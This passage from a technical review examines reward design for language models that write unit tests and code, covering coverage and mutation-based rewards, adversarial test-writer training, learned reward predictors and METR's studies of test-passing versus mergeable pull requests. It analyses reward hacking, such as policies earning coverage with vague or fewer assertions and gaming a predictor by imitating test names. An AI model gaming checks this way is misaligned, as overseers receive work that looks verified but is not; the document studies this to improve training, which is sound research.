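The evidence on high coverage is mixed. Several older studies of small programs, which Inozemtseva and Holmes review, found that fault detection improved fastest at high coverage. But even full coverage guarantees very little. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports test suites with 100% coverage that detected only 4% of mutants.

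The *causal* variety best explains why results from developers' suites don't carry over to training. Developers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so coverage and suite size rise together, and those tests include checks that catch faults. A reward for coverage directly encourages only running the code, so a model can earn it without writing more checks. Training CVeDRL, the test writer from the previous section, raised its branch coverage on HumanEval+ from 73% to 98%, while its average number of assertions fell by almost half.

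Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth type of Goodhart effect is *adversarial*, in which someone with different aims exploits the measure. Reward hacking can look similar even if the model has no such intent. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Such a pair can exist even when the proxy and the true reward are highly correlated on average.

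The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, cites Skalse and colleagues for the claim that sustained optimisation toward an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. This claim goes further than Skalse and colleagues' proof, which doesn't establish what training will do.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens over the course of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for true quality, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. When they simply picked the best-scoring of *n* answers, the true score followed the curve

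true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved from the original policy (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance). The initial rate of gain is α, and β controls how quickly the gain disappears. The true score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, and every step after that makes the answers worse while the proxy score keeps rising. With regressional error alone, the curve would never turn down. The proxies in this experiment were learned judges, which make different mistakes from a coverage tool, so the curve may not have the same shape for coverage. The experiment does show why a designer can't decide when to stop from a rising proxy score alone.

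### What one more assertion is worth

Under CVeDRL's basic reward, a test suite with full coverage receives 1 for execution if it passes and −1.5 if an assertion fails, so the reward for passing is 2.5 higher.

Suppose a suite already has full coverage and would pass, and the policy considers one more assertion, which has probability *p* of being right. Coverage can't rise any further, so the assertion earns nothing if it is right. If it is wrong, the suite loses 2.5. The expected change in reward is

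−2.5(1 − *p*)

which is −0.25 when *p* is 0.9. In the delivery-fee example, this is the price of adding suite D's boundary test to suite C, and a policy that gets such answers right nine times out of ten does better without it.

Below full coverage, another assertion can raise the expected reward by reaching a new branch, but only if it is very likely to be correct. If a passing suite has 90% coverage and one more test would bring it to 100%, leaving the test out gives a certain reward of 0.9. Including it gives an average reward of 2.5*p* − 1.5, where *p* is the probability that the test is correct, and this is higher only if *p* is above 0.96. A policy that is right 95% of the time therefore gets more reward on average by leaving the last branches untested. This would explain the preference for ordinary inputs that Shi and colleagues saw under this reward. Their exponential shaping lowers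 the required reliability. With the illustrative α of 3, a suite with 90% coverage gets a reward of only 0.73, and the threshold for *p* falls to 0.89. The shaping doesn't change the expected loss of reward from an extra assertion at full coverage.

A call with a vague assertion like suite A's also reaches the last branch, and it gets all of the coverage with almost none of the risk.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the figure of 0.25 changes in size but not in direction before it reaches the policy. If two suites both have full coverage, the one with fewer chances to be wrong will get the higher reward more often, and training will favour it.

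### Are fewer assertions a problem?

Shi and colleagues counted the assertions in each suite. Their model wrote fewer after training on all three benchmarks, and about half as many as GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 4.38 | 2.41 | 5.35 |
| MBPP+ | 3.48 | 3.13 | 6.12 |
| LeetCode | 3.76 | 2.84 | 5.77 |

Their explanation is close to the derivation above. They suggest that the model writes the minimum needed to satisfy the coverage criteria because redundant cases increase the risk of a failed assertion.

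The ablation supports this explanation less clearly. A version trained on the basic reward, without the shaping or the difficulty weighting, averaged 3.64 assertions on HumanEval+ but 3.75 on MBPP+, slightly more than before training. Adding the shaping lowered the averages to 2.75 and 3.08. Perhaps the shaping brought more suites to full coverage, where another assertion adds risk but no benefit, but one training run per setting isn't enough to establish that.

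Shi and colleagues regard the shorter suites as an improvement because they leave out redundant tests and run faster. Some evidence supports this view. In a pilot study for *MIST-RL*, a model wrote 20 tests per problem, and the first five typically caught more than 85% of the planted faults that the full set caught. About 60% of the later assertions checked logic in which earlier tests had already caught every planted fault. CVeDRL's tests also became better at picking correct programs, and only about 10 suites per program were needed to get most of the benefit.

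Shi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their tests filter out incorrect code effectively but cannot distinguish whether solutions are correct. This brief remark is a little hard to interpret, but it most likely means that the tests reject obviously broken programs and have trouble separating correct programs from nearly correct ones. They propose using code mutation to fix this, which would make sense if the tests were checking too little.

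A comparison with CodeRM, the larger test writer, also suggests that longer suites have some value. CodeRM's suites averaged 7.15 assertions on HumanEval+, and only 33% of them passed the reference implementation, compared with 86% for CVeDRL. Tests that are right only a third of the time should make the choice among programs worse under the previous section's rule, which assumes one assertion per suite. But CodeRM and CVeDRL were equally good at choosing among Llama 3 8B's programs.

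The same calculation can be extended to a suite of *K* assertions, which a correct program passes with probability *p*^*K*. Shi and colleagues take the probability that an incorrect program passes as (1 − *pc*)^*K*, where *c* is coverage. Seven assertions that are each right about 86% of the time would produce CodeRM's pass rate of 33%. Such a suite would reject most correct programs but nearly all incorrect ones, so a pass is informative.

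Using coverage for *c* assumes that every valid assertion on a faulty branch exposes the fault. Replacing *c* with *d*, the actual probability of exposing the fault, shows what depends on that assumption. In the table, *p* is 0.9 and every suite has full coverage. The voting margin is the chance that a correct program passes minus the chance that an incorrect one does, so a higher margin means better selection.

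| Assertions | Correct program passes | Expected execution reward | Voting margin, *d* = 1 | Voting margin, *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 59% | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 43% | −0.42 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

If every valid assertion exposes the fault, one or two are enough, and the reward pushes the policy in the right direction. If only three in ten do, a suite of five has more than twice the margin of a suite of one, and the reward still favours the suite of one. (The calculation treats assertions as independent. Near-duplicates would add risk without adding any margin, which is the best argument for cutting them.)

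Whether 2.41 assertions is efficient therefore depends on how often the remaining assertions expose faults, which neither coverage nor the number of assertions measures. Selection accuracy is a closer measure, but it also rises when more of the expected results are right. On HumanEval+, training raised the pass rate from 34% to 86%, which could account for much of the improvement in selection accuracy.

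To test whether the missing assertions mattered, a researcher could compare the share of faulty programs that the suites reject before and after training, counting only suites that pass the reference implementation and have similar coverage. If the shorter suites caught as many faults, the missing assertions were redundant. If they caught fewer, the policy gained reward by checking less. A researcher could also delete assertions from GPT-4o's suites until they averaged 2.41 assertions and measure how much fault detection fell.

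Mutants would be the easiest faulty programs to produce, but real bugs would give more convincing evidence. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) sets out to use both to test whether the 2014 correlations hold for model-written suites. Its design includes cases where the code shown to the model is already faulty, which CVeDRL's training leaves out because the policy is given only solutions that are supposed to be correct. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show whether fault detection peaks and then falls, as Gao and colleagues found for quality.

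### When every suite reaches full coverage

Most models already score close to the maximum coverage on short programs. In Shi and colleagues' tests on HumanEval+, five of the seven models had branch coverage between 94.6% and 97.5%, while their pass rates ranged from 33% to 86%. *The Verification Horizon* calls it *signal saturation* when a policy improves until its reward no longer gives it useful guidance.

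If every suite in a GRPO group has full coverage, the coverage term adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out. The other reward terms then determine which suites are reinforced.

Suppose a policy writes suites A, C and D for the fee function, and a fourth that is the same as D except that it expects a parcel of exactly 10 to cost 8. All four run every branch. Under CVeDRL's basic reward, including the point for correct form, the first three earn 2 and the fourth gets −0.5. The advantages are +0.58 for A, C and D, and −1.73 for the fourth. The vague suite gets as much credit as the best one, and the strongest push is away from the suite that checks the boundary but expects the wrong fee. The policy could learn to calculate the boundary fee correctly, or it could learn to leave boundaries out, which is easier and earns the same reward.

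When coverage is nearly full, small differences in it can matter too much, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. If three passing suites have full coverage and a fourth has 98% because it misses one branch, that miss affects the policy as much as missing half the program would, even if the branch only prints an unimportant error message.

How soon coverage stops distinguishing between test suites depends on the programs. Two calls are enough to saturate coverage of the fee function. On the harder LeetCode problems, CVeDRL's branch coverage rose from 61% before training to 92% afterwards, and GPT-4o's was 84%. Coverage could therefore still distinguish suites that ran most of a program from suites that didn't.

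## Rewarding tests for the faults they catch

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite detects faults in a program, which coverage does not measure. A tool first checks that the tests pass on the reference implementation, then runs them on mutants, which are copies of the implementation with one planted fault each. The suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number made.

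Here are four mutants of the delivery-fee function, with the fee each one returns for the three calls in suite D:

| Mutant | (12, True), should be 6 | (3, False), should be 5 | (10, False), should be 5 | Suites that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | B, C, D |
| Subtract 3 instead of adding it | 0 | 5 | 5 | B, C, D |
| Add 2 instead of subtracting it | 10 | 5 | 5 | B, C, D |
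| "10 or over" instead of "over 10" | 6 | 5 | 8 | D |

Suite A kills none of the mutants, because each one returns a number and A checks only that the result isn't None. B makes just the first call and kills three. C's extra call kills no more, and D's call at exactly 10 kills the last mutant. The scores for A to D are 0%, 75%, 75% and 100%.

B now scores higher than A, with half of A's branch coverage. In a GRPO group of these four suites, A would have an advantage of −1.67, B and C would each have +0.33, and D would have +1.00. Rewarding branch coverage gave A and D the same positive advantage and pushed the policy away from B.

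The score depends on which mutants the tool happens to make. B and C tie here, but a fifth mutant that gave everyone the members' discount would separate them. It would charge a non-member 3 for a light parcel instead of 5, which C would catch but B wouldn't.

### Paying only for new kills

Rewarding the total mutation score would still not penalize a policy for adding redundant tests. *MIST-RL* therefore rewards each test for what it adds to that score. For every function, its scorer makes mutants with six kinds of edit, such as swapping arithmetic operators or changing constants. Edits to comparisons target boundaries, so `x < y` becomes `x <= y`, `x >= y` or `x != y`. The policy writes its tests in order, and the scorer records the mutants killed so far.

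| Result of the test | Reward |
|---|---|
| It fails on the reference implementation | −1 |
| It passes but kills nothing new | −0.5 × e^(*t*/10), where *t* is its place in the suite |
| It passes and kills something new | 3 × new kills, plus 0.05 × assertion score |

A useless second test is penalised by 0.61 and a useless tenth by 1.36. Kills on more complex lines are meant to count for more. The assertion score is a rule of thumb that gives more credit for specific checks, such as exact equality or an expected exception, than for a generic true-or-false check. It is capped so the policy can't keep raising it by adding assertions, and a test that kills nothing new doesn't receive it.

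In suite D, (12, True) earns 9 for three kills, (3, False) loses 0.61, and (10, False) earns 3 for killing the boundary mutant. These figures leave out the small assertion scores and count every kill equally. The marginal coverage reward instead gave half the total to (3, False) and nothing to (10, False).

This also changes the incentive to add an assertion. Under CVeDRL's reward, an extra assertion at full coverage earned nothing if it was right and lost 2.5 if it was wrong. Here the boundary test earns 3 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so it is worth including if the policy has more than a 25% chance of getting the fee right. That threshold follows from the paper's list of settings. The algorithm in its appendix instead uses about 1 for a kill and −10 for a failing test, which would raise the threshold to about 91%.

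The two descriptions also differ on how to add up the rewards. The main text divides the sum by the square root of the number of tests. Suite B would then get 9, and B with the boundary test added would get 12 ÷ √2, or about 8.5, so the reward would favour leaving that test out. A second test would have to earn at least 41% of what the first one did to avoid lowering the total reward. The appendix returns the sum undivided, which favours the longer suite. The trained model writes about six tests per function, which is easier to explain with the plain sum.

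### What the kill reward achieved

*MIST-RL* started from CodeRM-8B, so comparing the two shows what this training added. Qwen3-14B is a larger general-purpose model. Pass rate here is the share of tests that the reference implementation passes.

| Benchmark | Model | Tests per suite | Pass rate | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeRM-8B | 7.61 | 70.6% | 45.5% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 74.3% | 58.7% |
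| | MIST-RL | 6.14 | 74.9% | 74.0% |
| MBPP+ | CodeRM-8B | 6.55 | 72.7% | 61.1% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 4.35 | 80.2% | 66.5% |
| | MIST-RL | 5.17 | 77.5% | 70.3% |
| DS-1000 | CodeRM-8B | 7.37 | 62.5% | 49.1% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 4.95 | 67.5% | 53.2% |
| | MIST-RL | 5.78 | 68.1% | 57.9% |

On HumanEval+, the trained model's tests killed mutants at a rate 28.5 points higher than CodeRM-8B's, with 19% fewer tests. Its pass rate rose by only four points, so most of the gain must come from tests that check more. For example, one function decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant of that function skips the first possible rotation. CodeRM-8B's tests missed the fault because none of their longer inputs needed that rotation. The trained model's tests caught it by including the list [2, 1], which does need it.

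Both parts of the reward seem to matter. When the scorer did not use the history of earlier kills, the mutation score on HumanEval+ fell from 74% to 65%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the mutation score stayed high, but the average suite grew from 6.1 tests to 14.2.

The benefit for choosing programs is much smaller. With ten candidate programs per problem, the tests picked a correct one for 48.8% of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's tests and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B's. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the lead over CodeRM-8B is five problems, and it shrinks to two with 20 candidates.

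*MIST-RL* attributes the improvement to the higher mutation score, but the baselines don't fit that explanation. Qwen3-14B's mutation score was 13 points higher than CodeRM-8B's, yet it was worse at choosing programs, getting ten fewer problems right when there were 20 candidates. Killing mutants and rejecting another model's wrong programs are related skills, but a policy can improve at one much faster than at the other.

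### Using a coder's mistakes as the faults

A designer who wants tests that reject a model's wrong programs can score the tests on programs the model writes. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train a test writer and a coder against each other with a method called UTRL. The test writer is given only the task description. The scorer runs its tests on a correct solution and a batch of the coder's programs, and discards any test that the correct solution fails. The test writer's main reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test.

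Suppose the coder writes four versions of the fee function. The first is correct, the second always returns 6, the third uses "10 or over", and the fourth charges 6 for any parcel over 10 and 5 for any other, whether or not the sender is a member. Suite D rejects the second and third, for a reward of 0.5. It kills all four mutants in the table above, yet it accepts the fourth version, which returns the right fee for all three of D's calls. A new test checking that a non-member pays 8 for a heavy parcel would reject the fourth version too and raise the reward to 0.75.

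A second term rewards tests for being right:

validity = valid tests ÷ the larger of (number of tests, τ)

Here τ is the minimum number of tests the designer wants. Without it, a suite with one trivial but correct test would score a perfect 1. If τ were 10, that suite would score 0.1. Each test also pairs an input with an expected output, which rules out suite A's vague assertions.

The coder's reward is the share of valid tests that its program passes. Training alternates between the two models. As the coder improves, its remaining mistakes become subtler, and the test writer has to find harder cases to earn the same reward. If the coder gets a task right every time, the test writer's main reward is zero for every suite. Only validity still counts, and any τ correct tests can satisfy it, however easy they are.

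Lee and colleagues used each model's tests to choose among candidate programs for competition problems. Tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as the same model's tests had before training. They were also better than tests from GPT-4.1, now an old model. The coder did about as well as one trained on ground-truth tests.

*ATGen* trains its test writer against a code generator that deliberately writes bugs the current test writer will miss, to avoid the "fixed-difficulty ceiling" of a static set of faults. UTRL's coder instead tries to write correct code, so its bugs are more like those a real coding model would make.

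### Scoring tests by how they change a vote

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* needs no correct solution. Its method, CURE, uses existing ground-truth tests to sort a model's programs into correct and incorrect, and the same model writes both the programs and the new tests. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The reward for a new test depends on both groups of programs. For a batch with six correct programs and ten incorrect ones:

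| New test | Reward |
|---|---|
| All correct programs pass, and 7 incorrect ones fail | +7 |
| Every program passes | 0 |
| A correct program fails, and 3 incorrect ones pass | −3 |
| Every program fails | 0 |

The tests are used to choose programs by vote. A test that rejects every program is plainly wrong, but it doesn't put any program ahead of the others, so the generous treatment in the last row makes sense.

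The formula comes from asking when such a vote works. Let *p* be the probability that a new test is right, *a* the probability that an incorrect program passes a right test, and *b* the probability that it passes a wrong one. A right test gives the correct program a lead with probability 1 − *a*, and a wrong test gives the incorrect program a lead with probability *b*. With enough tests, the vote favours the correct program if

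*p*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *p*)*b*

The rule used earlier for CVeDRL, *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*), is the special case in which incorrect programs pass every wrong test (*b* = 1) and 1 − *a* equals coverage. Assuming *b* = 1 is very pessimistic, because a wrong program has to make the same mistake as a wrong test to pass it, and there are many ways to be wrong. After CURE's training, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was only 9.1%, so a vote can work when 13% of the tests are right. This probably helps explain why CodeRM's tests chose programs as well as CVeDRL's did, even though the reference implementation passed only a third of CodeRM's suites.

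A simpler reward, 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise, would give full marks to a trivial test. In CURE's experiments, *a* and *b* were higher with this reward, at 42.2% and 14.7%. Under the full reward, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gained an average of 37.8 points in test accuracy, 5.3 in writing a correct program on the first attempt, and 9.0 in choosing the best of 16 programs. Training only the coder didn't make its tests more accurate.

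### Mutants that no test can kill

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If a loop counter starts at zero and goes up by one, `while i < n` and `while i != n` stop at the same point for any *n* of zero or more, so no test can tell them apart. *MIST-RL* makes this substitution. It filters its mutants with simple checks, such as whether a changed constant has a new value, but a program can behave the same with a different constant.

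These *equivalent mutants* do less harm to GRPO than to a published score. If a fifth of a function's mutants are unkillable, every suite's score is 20% lower than it should be, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this common factor. The factor still matters when the reward has other terms, because kills then count for less than intended. Equivalent mutants also make it harder to know when to stop, since a surviving mutant may be equivalent or may reveal a gap in the tests.

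### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Real bugs are often not small, single edits like mutants. *MIST-RL* cites a 2014 study by Just, Jalali and colleagues, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, to support using mutants to simulate logic errors. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier research shows that mutation score tracks the detection of real faults, and does so better than coverage. Like the studies of coverage, that research predates test writers trained to raise the score, so it can't show whether the relationship holds after such training.

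In a newer study, Huang and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with *MIST-RL*'s method and tried its tests on CodeContests, where the faulty programs are wrong answers that people submitted to programming competitions. Although the training reward was based only on mutants, the share of these wrong answers that the model's tests caught, using up to five tests, rose from 11.6% to 32.4%.

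Much of that gain may have come from tests having correct expected results. The share of tests that passed on the reference implementation also rose, from 14% to 64%, and a test with a wrong expected result can't be credited with catching a fault. A simpler reward, based on correct tests and total mutation score, raised the share of mutants killed on library functions from 14.5% to 18.9%, but the share of human mistakes caught fell from 11.6% to 10.0%. A gain on mutants therefore doesn't always lead to a gain on real faults, although a drop this small could be chance.

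Engineers seem to find tests aimed at mutants useful. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that generates mutants and writes tests to kill them, across thousands of Android classes. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests, including many that added no line coverage. Acceptance is a judgement of usefulness and doesn't establish that the tests later caught bugs.

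### The cost of running mutants

A coverage tool runs a test suite once, but mutation testing can require running every test on every mutant. With ten tests and 200 mutants, a single attempt can take up to 2,000 test runs.

Huang and colleagues cut the time to score one test suite from about 110 seconds to about 1, largely by building each function's mutants once in advance and reusing them for every suite. Their training run scored 256 suites at each of 240 steps, or 61,440 in total. Scoring these one at a time would take about 78 days at 110 seconds each and 17 hours at one second each. Even with the faster scoring, running tests and mutants took up about 60% of training time, and the researchers left functions with more than 500 mutants out of one evaluation to keep it manageable.

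*MIST-RL* saves time by not running later tests on mutants that earlier tests have killed. It also filters the mutants beforehand. The paper says that the scorer keeps the mutants that a simple smoke test can kill, which would discard the hard ones that the method is supposed to reward tests for killing. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but anyone copying the method should check what the filter removes.

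### When the reference implementation is wrong

In the earlier case where the delivery company's rules say "10 or more", the programmer wrote `weight > 10`, so the fourth mutant, "10 or over", is the correct program. Suite D gets its perfect mutation score partly by rejecting it.

A test with the right fee for a parcel of exactly 10 would fail on the reference implementation and lose reward. The test with the wrong fee earns 3 under *MIST-RL*'s settings. Adding that test would not change a coverage reward, since D already has full coverage. Because the mutation reward encourages boundary tests more than a coverage reward does, it also does more to encourage tests that enforce a mistake at the boundary.

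TestGen-LLM adds tests to a project's existing suite, and Liang and colleagues note that these tests preserve the code's observed behaviour. They help an engineer who is reorganising old code check whether anything has changed. They don't show that the old behaviour was right, even if their mutation score is high.

UTRL has the same weakness because it uses a solution presumed correct to determine which tests are valid. If that solution gets the boundary wrong, a coder that follows the company's rules loses reward, and the test writer gains reward for catching the supposed mistake.

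CURE avoids relying on a single program, but it depends on its ground-truth tests. Suppose those tests are as weak as suite B. The program that always returns 6 will pass them, so CURE will label it correct. A new test that expects 5 for a non-member's light parcel is right, but this "correct" program fails it, so the test cannot earn reward and may lose it. This discourages the policy from writing tests stricter than the ground-truth tests, at least whenever the coder produces a wrong program that only the stricter tests would catch.

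### Predicting the result instead of running the tests

Bruches and colleagues trained a reward model, RM-RF, to judge a new test without running it. The model reads a source file, its existing tests and the new test, then predicts whether the suite will compile and run successfully, whether coverage will rise, and whether the suite will kill more mutants. The training examples were in Java, Python and Go, and the researchers had obtained their outcomes by running the code. A 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in under three hours, while building and running everything took several days.

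The best version, with 7 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 0.69. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) This version scored 0.76 for coverage but only 0.63 for mutants killed, which is the slowest of the three outcomes to measure and so the most useful to predict. The smallest model tested averaged 0.53 without any training for the task. On new projects, with tests written by other models, the best version scored mostly between 0.54 and 0.61.

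Bruches and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual shares of useful tests, meaning those that run correctly and raise either coverage or the mutation score. For GPT-5's tests the totals look close, with 33% predicted and 36% actual. But the errors cancel out across languages:

| Tests written by GPT-5 | Actually useful | Predicted useful |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 67% | 41% |
| Java | 7% | 27% |
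| Python | 19% | 28% |
| Overall | 36% | 33% |

In Java, even if RM-RF found every useful test, nearly three-quarters of the tests it approved would be useless. An accurate average is enough for comparing models, but a reward has to be accurate for individual attempts. Used as a reward for Java tests, RM-RF would mostly reinforce bad attempts.

Predicting test results instead of running the tests also gives the policy a new way to game the reward. A test's name doesn't affect its score when the scorer runs it, but a model that only reads the test may have learned that tests with names like `test_exact_boundary` usually kill mutants. The policy can then earn reward by imitating the look of a good test. A yes-or-no prediction also doesn't show which mutants were killed, so the scorer can't keep the history that *MIST-RL* uses to detect redundancy. RM-RF was trained on tests written by people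 and existing models, while a policy in training will gradually write tests unlike any of them.

Bruches and colleagues haven't tried RM-RF as a reward in reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how quickly these problems would appear. It would be safer to use RM-RF to screen out unpromising tests before running the rest. Masud and colleagues recommend reporting how well a proxy's ranking agrees with the real measurement, and checking whether that agreement falls during training. For a predictor of mutation results, a designer can do this by running the mutants on a random sample of attempts.

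## Passing tests and being judged good code

A model that writes programs usually receives a reward of 1 if its program passes someone else's tests and 0 if it doesn't. This reward can be wrong in either direction. A *false pass* is an incorrect program that passes the tests, like the delivery-fee function that always returns 6 and passes suite B. A *false failure* is a correct program that fails the tests. Suppose the task requires an error for a negative weight, and a hidden test also requires the error message to read "weight must be positive". A program whose error message reads "negative weight" meets all the task's requirements but receives a reward of 0.

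Tests also fail to measure much of what makes code good. If a programmer copies the correct fee rule into three separate files, every test passes, but the next person to raise the surcharge has to find all three copies. Better tests can reduce false passes and false failures, but testing the fee itself would not detect the copies.

With GRPO, one grading mistake can decide what the policy learns from a task. If eight attempts at a hard task are all wrong but one passes the tests, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38 each, so the policy learns only the mistake from that task. If all eight are right but one fails the tests, that one gets −2.65. By contrast, a tidy program and an untidy one that both pass get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

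### Measuring a test suite's mistakes

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured both kinds of mistake on programming-competition problems. A suite's *precision* is the share of the programs it accepts that are really correct, and its *recall* is the share of correct programs that it accepts. False passes lower precision, and false failures lower recall. To find out which programs were really correct, He and colleagues submitted them to the competition site's own judge or ran the official tests. They then compared an existing dataset, TACO, whose test inputs came directly from a language model, with their own tests. These are the results on the hardest problems:

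| Programs written by | TACO precision | TACO recall | HardTests precision | HardTests recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.8% | 90.0% | 55.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34.1% | 84.5% | 59.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 96.4% |

Fewer than one in five of the smallest model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. The share was much higher for GPT-4o's programs. He et al. attribute this difference to weaker programmers writing more programs that give the right answer too slowly, which small tests don't catch. Among the models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's.

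Arithmetic gives another reason. Let *q* be the share of attempts that are correct, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

precision = *qr* ÷ (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

If half of the attempts are correct, a test suite that accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones has a precision of 95%. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, its precision falls to 15%, because wrong programs far outnumber correct ones. A suite that works well for a strong model can therefore give mostly undeserved rewards to a weak one, or to any model on problems it rarely solves.

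### Eighteen tasks and a manual review

Competition problems have a definite right answer, but in an ordinary software project, a maintainer decides whether to merge each *pull request*, a programmer's proposed change to the shared code. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with this broader judgement.

METR's *Research Update* used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the original programmer's tests. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original solution online.

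The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, looking for five kinds of problem, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

| Problem found in the review | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
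| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row differs much between the columns. Passing the tests was a good sign that the program worked, although one of the four passing pull requests still had a functional fault. Passing gave almost no information about documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests. A policy trained only on hidden tests gets no reward for any of these.

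Only four of the reviewed pull requests had passed the tests, so the comparison between 38% and zero is less dramatic than it looks. If maintainers would merge half of all passing work, they would still reject four in a row about one time in 16. The problems were also fairly quick to fix. METR estimated, in what it calls very rough figures, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original maintainer had spent on the whole task.

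METR lists other reasons for caution. Both projects are mature and have unusually strict standards, and the tasks all came with many tests, which may make them more clearly defined than ordinary work. The agent was also basic, and better prompts or examples from the project might have prevented some of the omissions.

### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four active maintainers as reviewers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks. 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to ignore whether it included new tests, which the agents hadn't been told to write.

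METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose work the reviewers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

The models' average score on the benchmark's tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of tasks on which maintainers would merge their work. Adjusting for inconsistent reviewing reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that the maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the changes that passed the tests, or nearer 60% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as about half of test-passing work being unfit to merge, even after the adjustment.

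The adjustment makes the strong assumption that every rejection of a human change was a reviewing error, and that a good change by a model would have been equally likely to suffer it. The issues were old, so a project's standards may have changed since, which would make some of the rejections legitimate. On the other hand, reviewers might have approved some human changes because they recognised them as ones the project had merged years before. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. Using those limits in the adjustment puts the share of passing work that maintainers would reject between about 30% and 50%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

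The study also doesn't measure how often two reviewers disagree about the same change, since the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different ones. But the low acceptance rate for human changes suggests that the final decision depends partly on the reviewer. On average, the reviewers rated human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so reviewers being picky about final details doesn't explain the gap.

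Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some rejected changes didn't fix the issue or had bugs, and others fixed it but broke something else. These are false passes that better tests could in principle have caught. Maintainers rejected other changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

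The agents had only one attempt, whereas the human changes in the comparison were finished versions, which programmers usually revise after a maintainer comments on them. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and a short comment might have been enough to fix some of the style problems. This matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, but less for the reward, because training rewards the attempt as submitted. Work that passed the tests would have received full marks even if a maintainer would have sent it back.

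METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is several generations old by late 2026.

Acceptance rates in live projects are also lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, in which projects accepted between 35% and 64%. At the time, headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. Maintainers can decline a pull request for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as having no use for the feature, so acceptance rates aren't a direct measure of false passes either.

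### Tests that reject correct work

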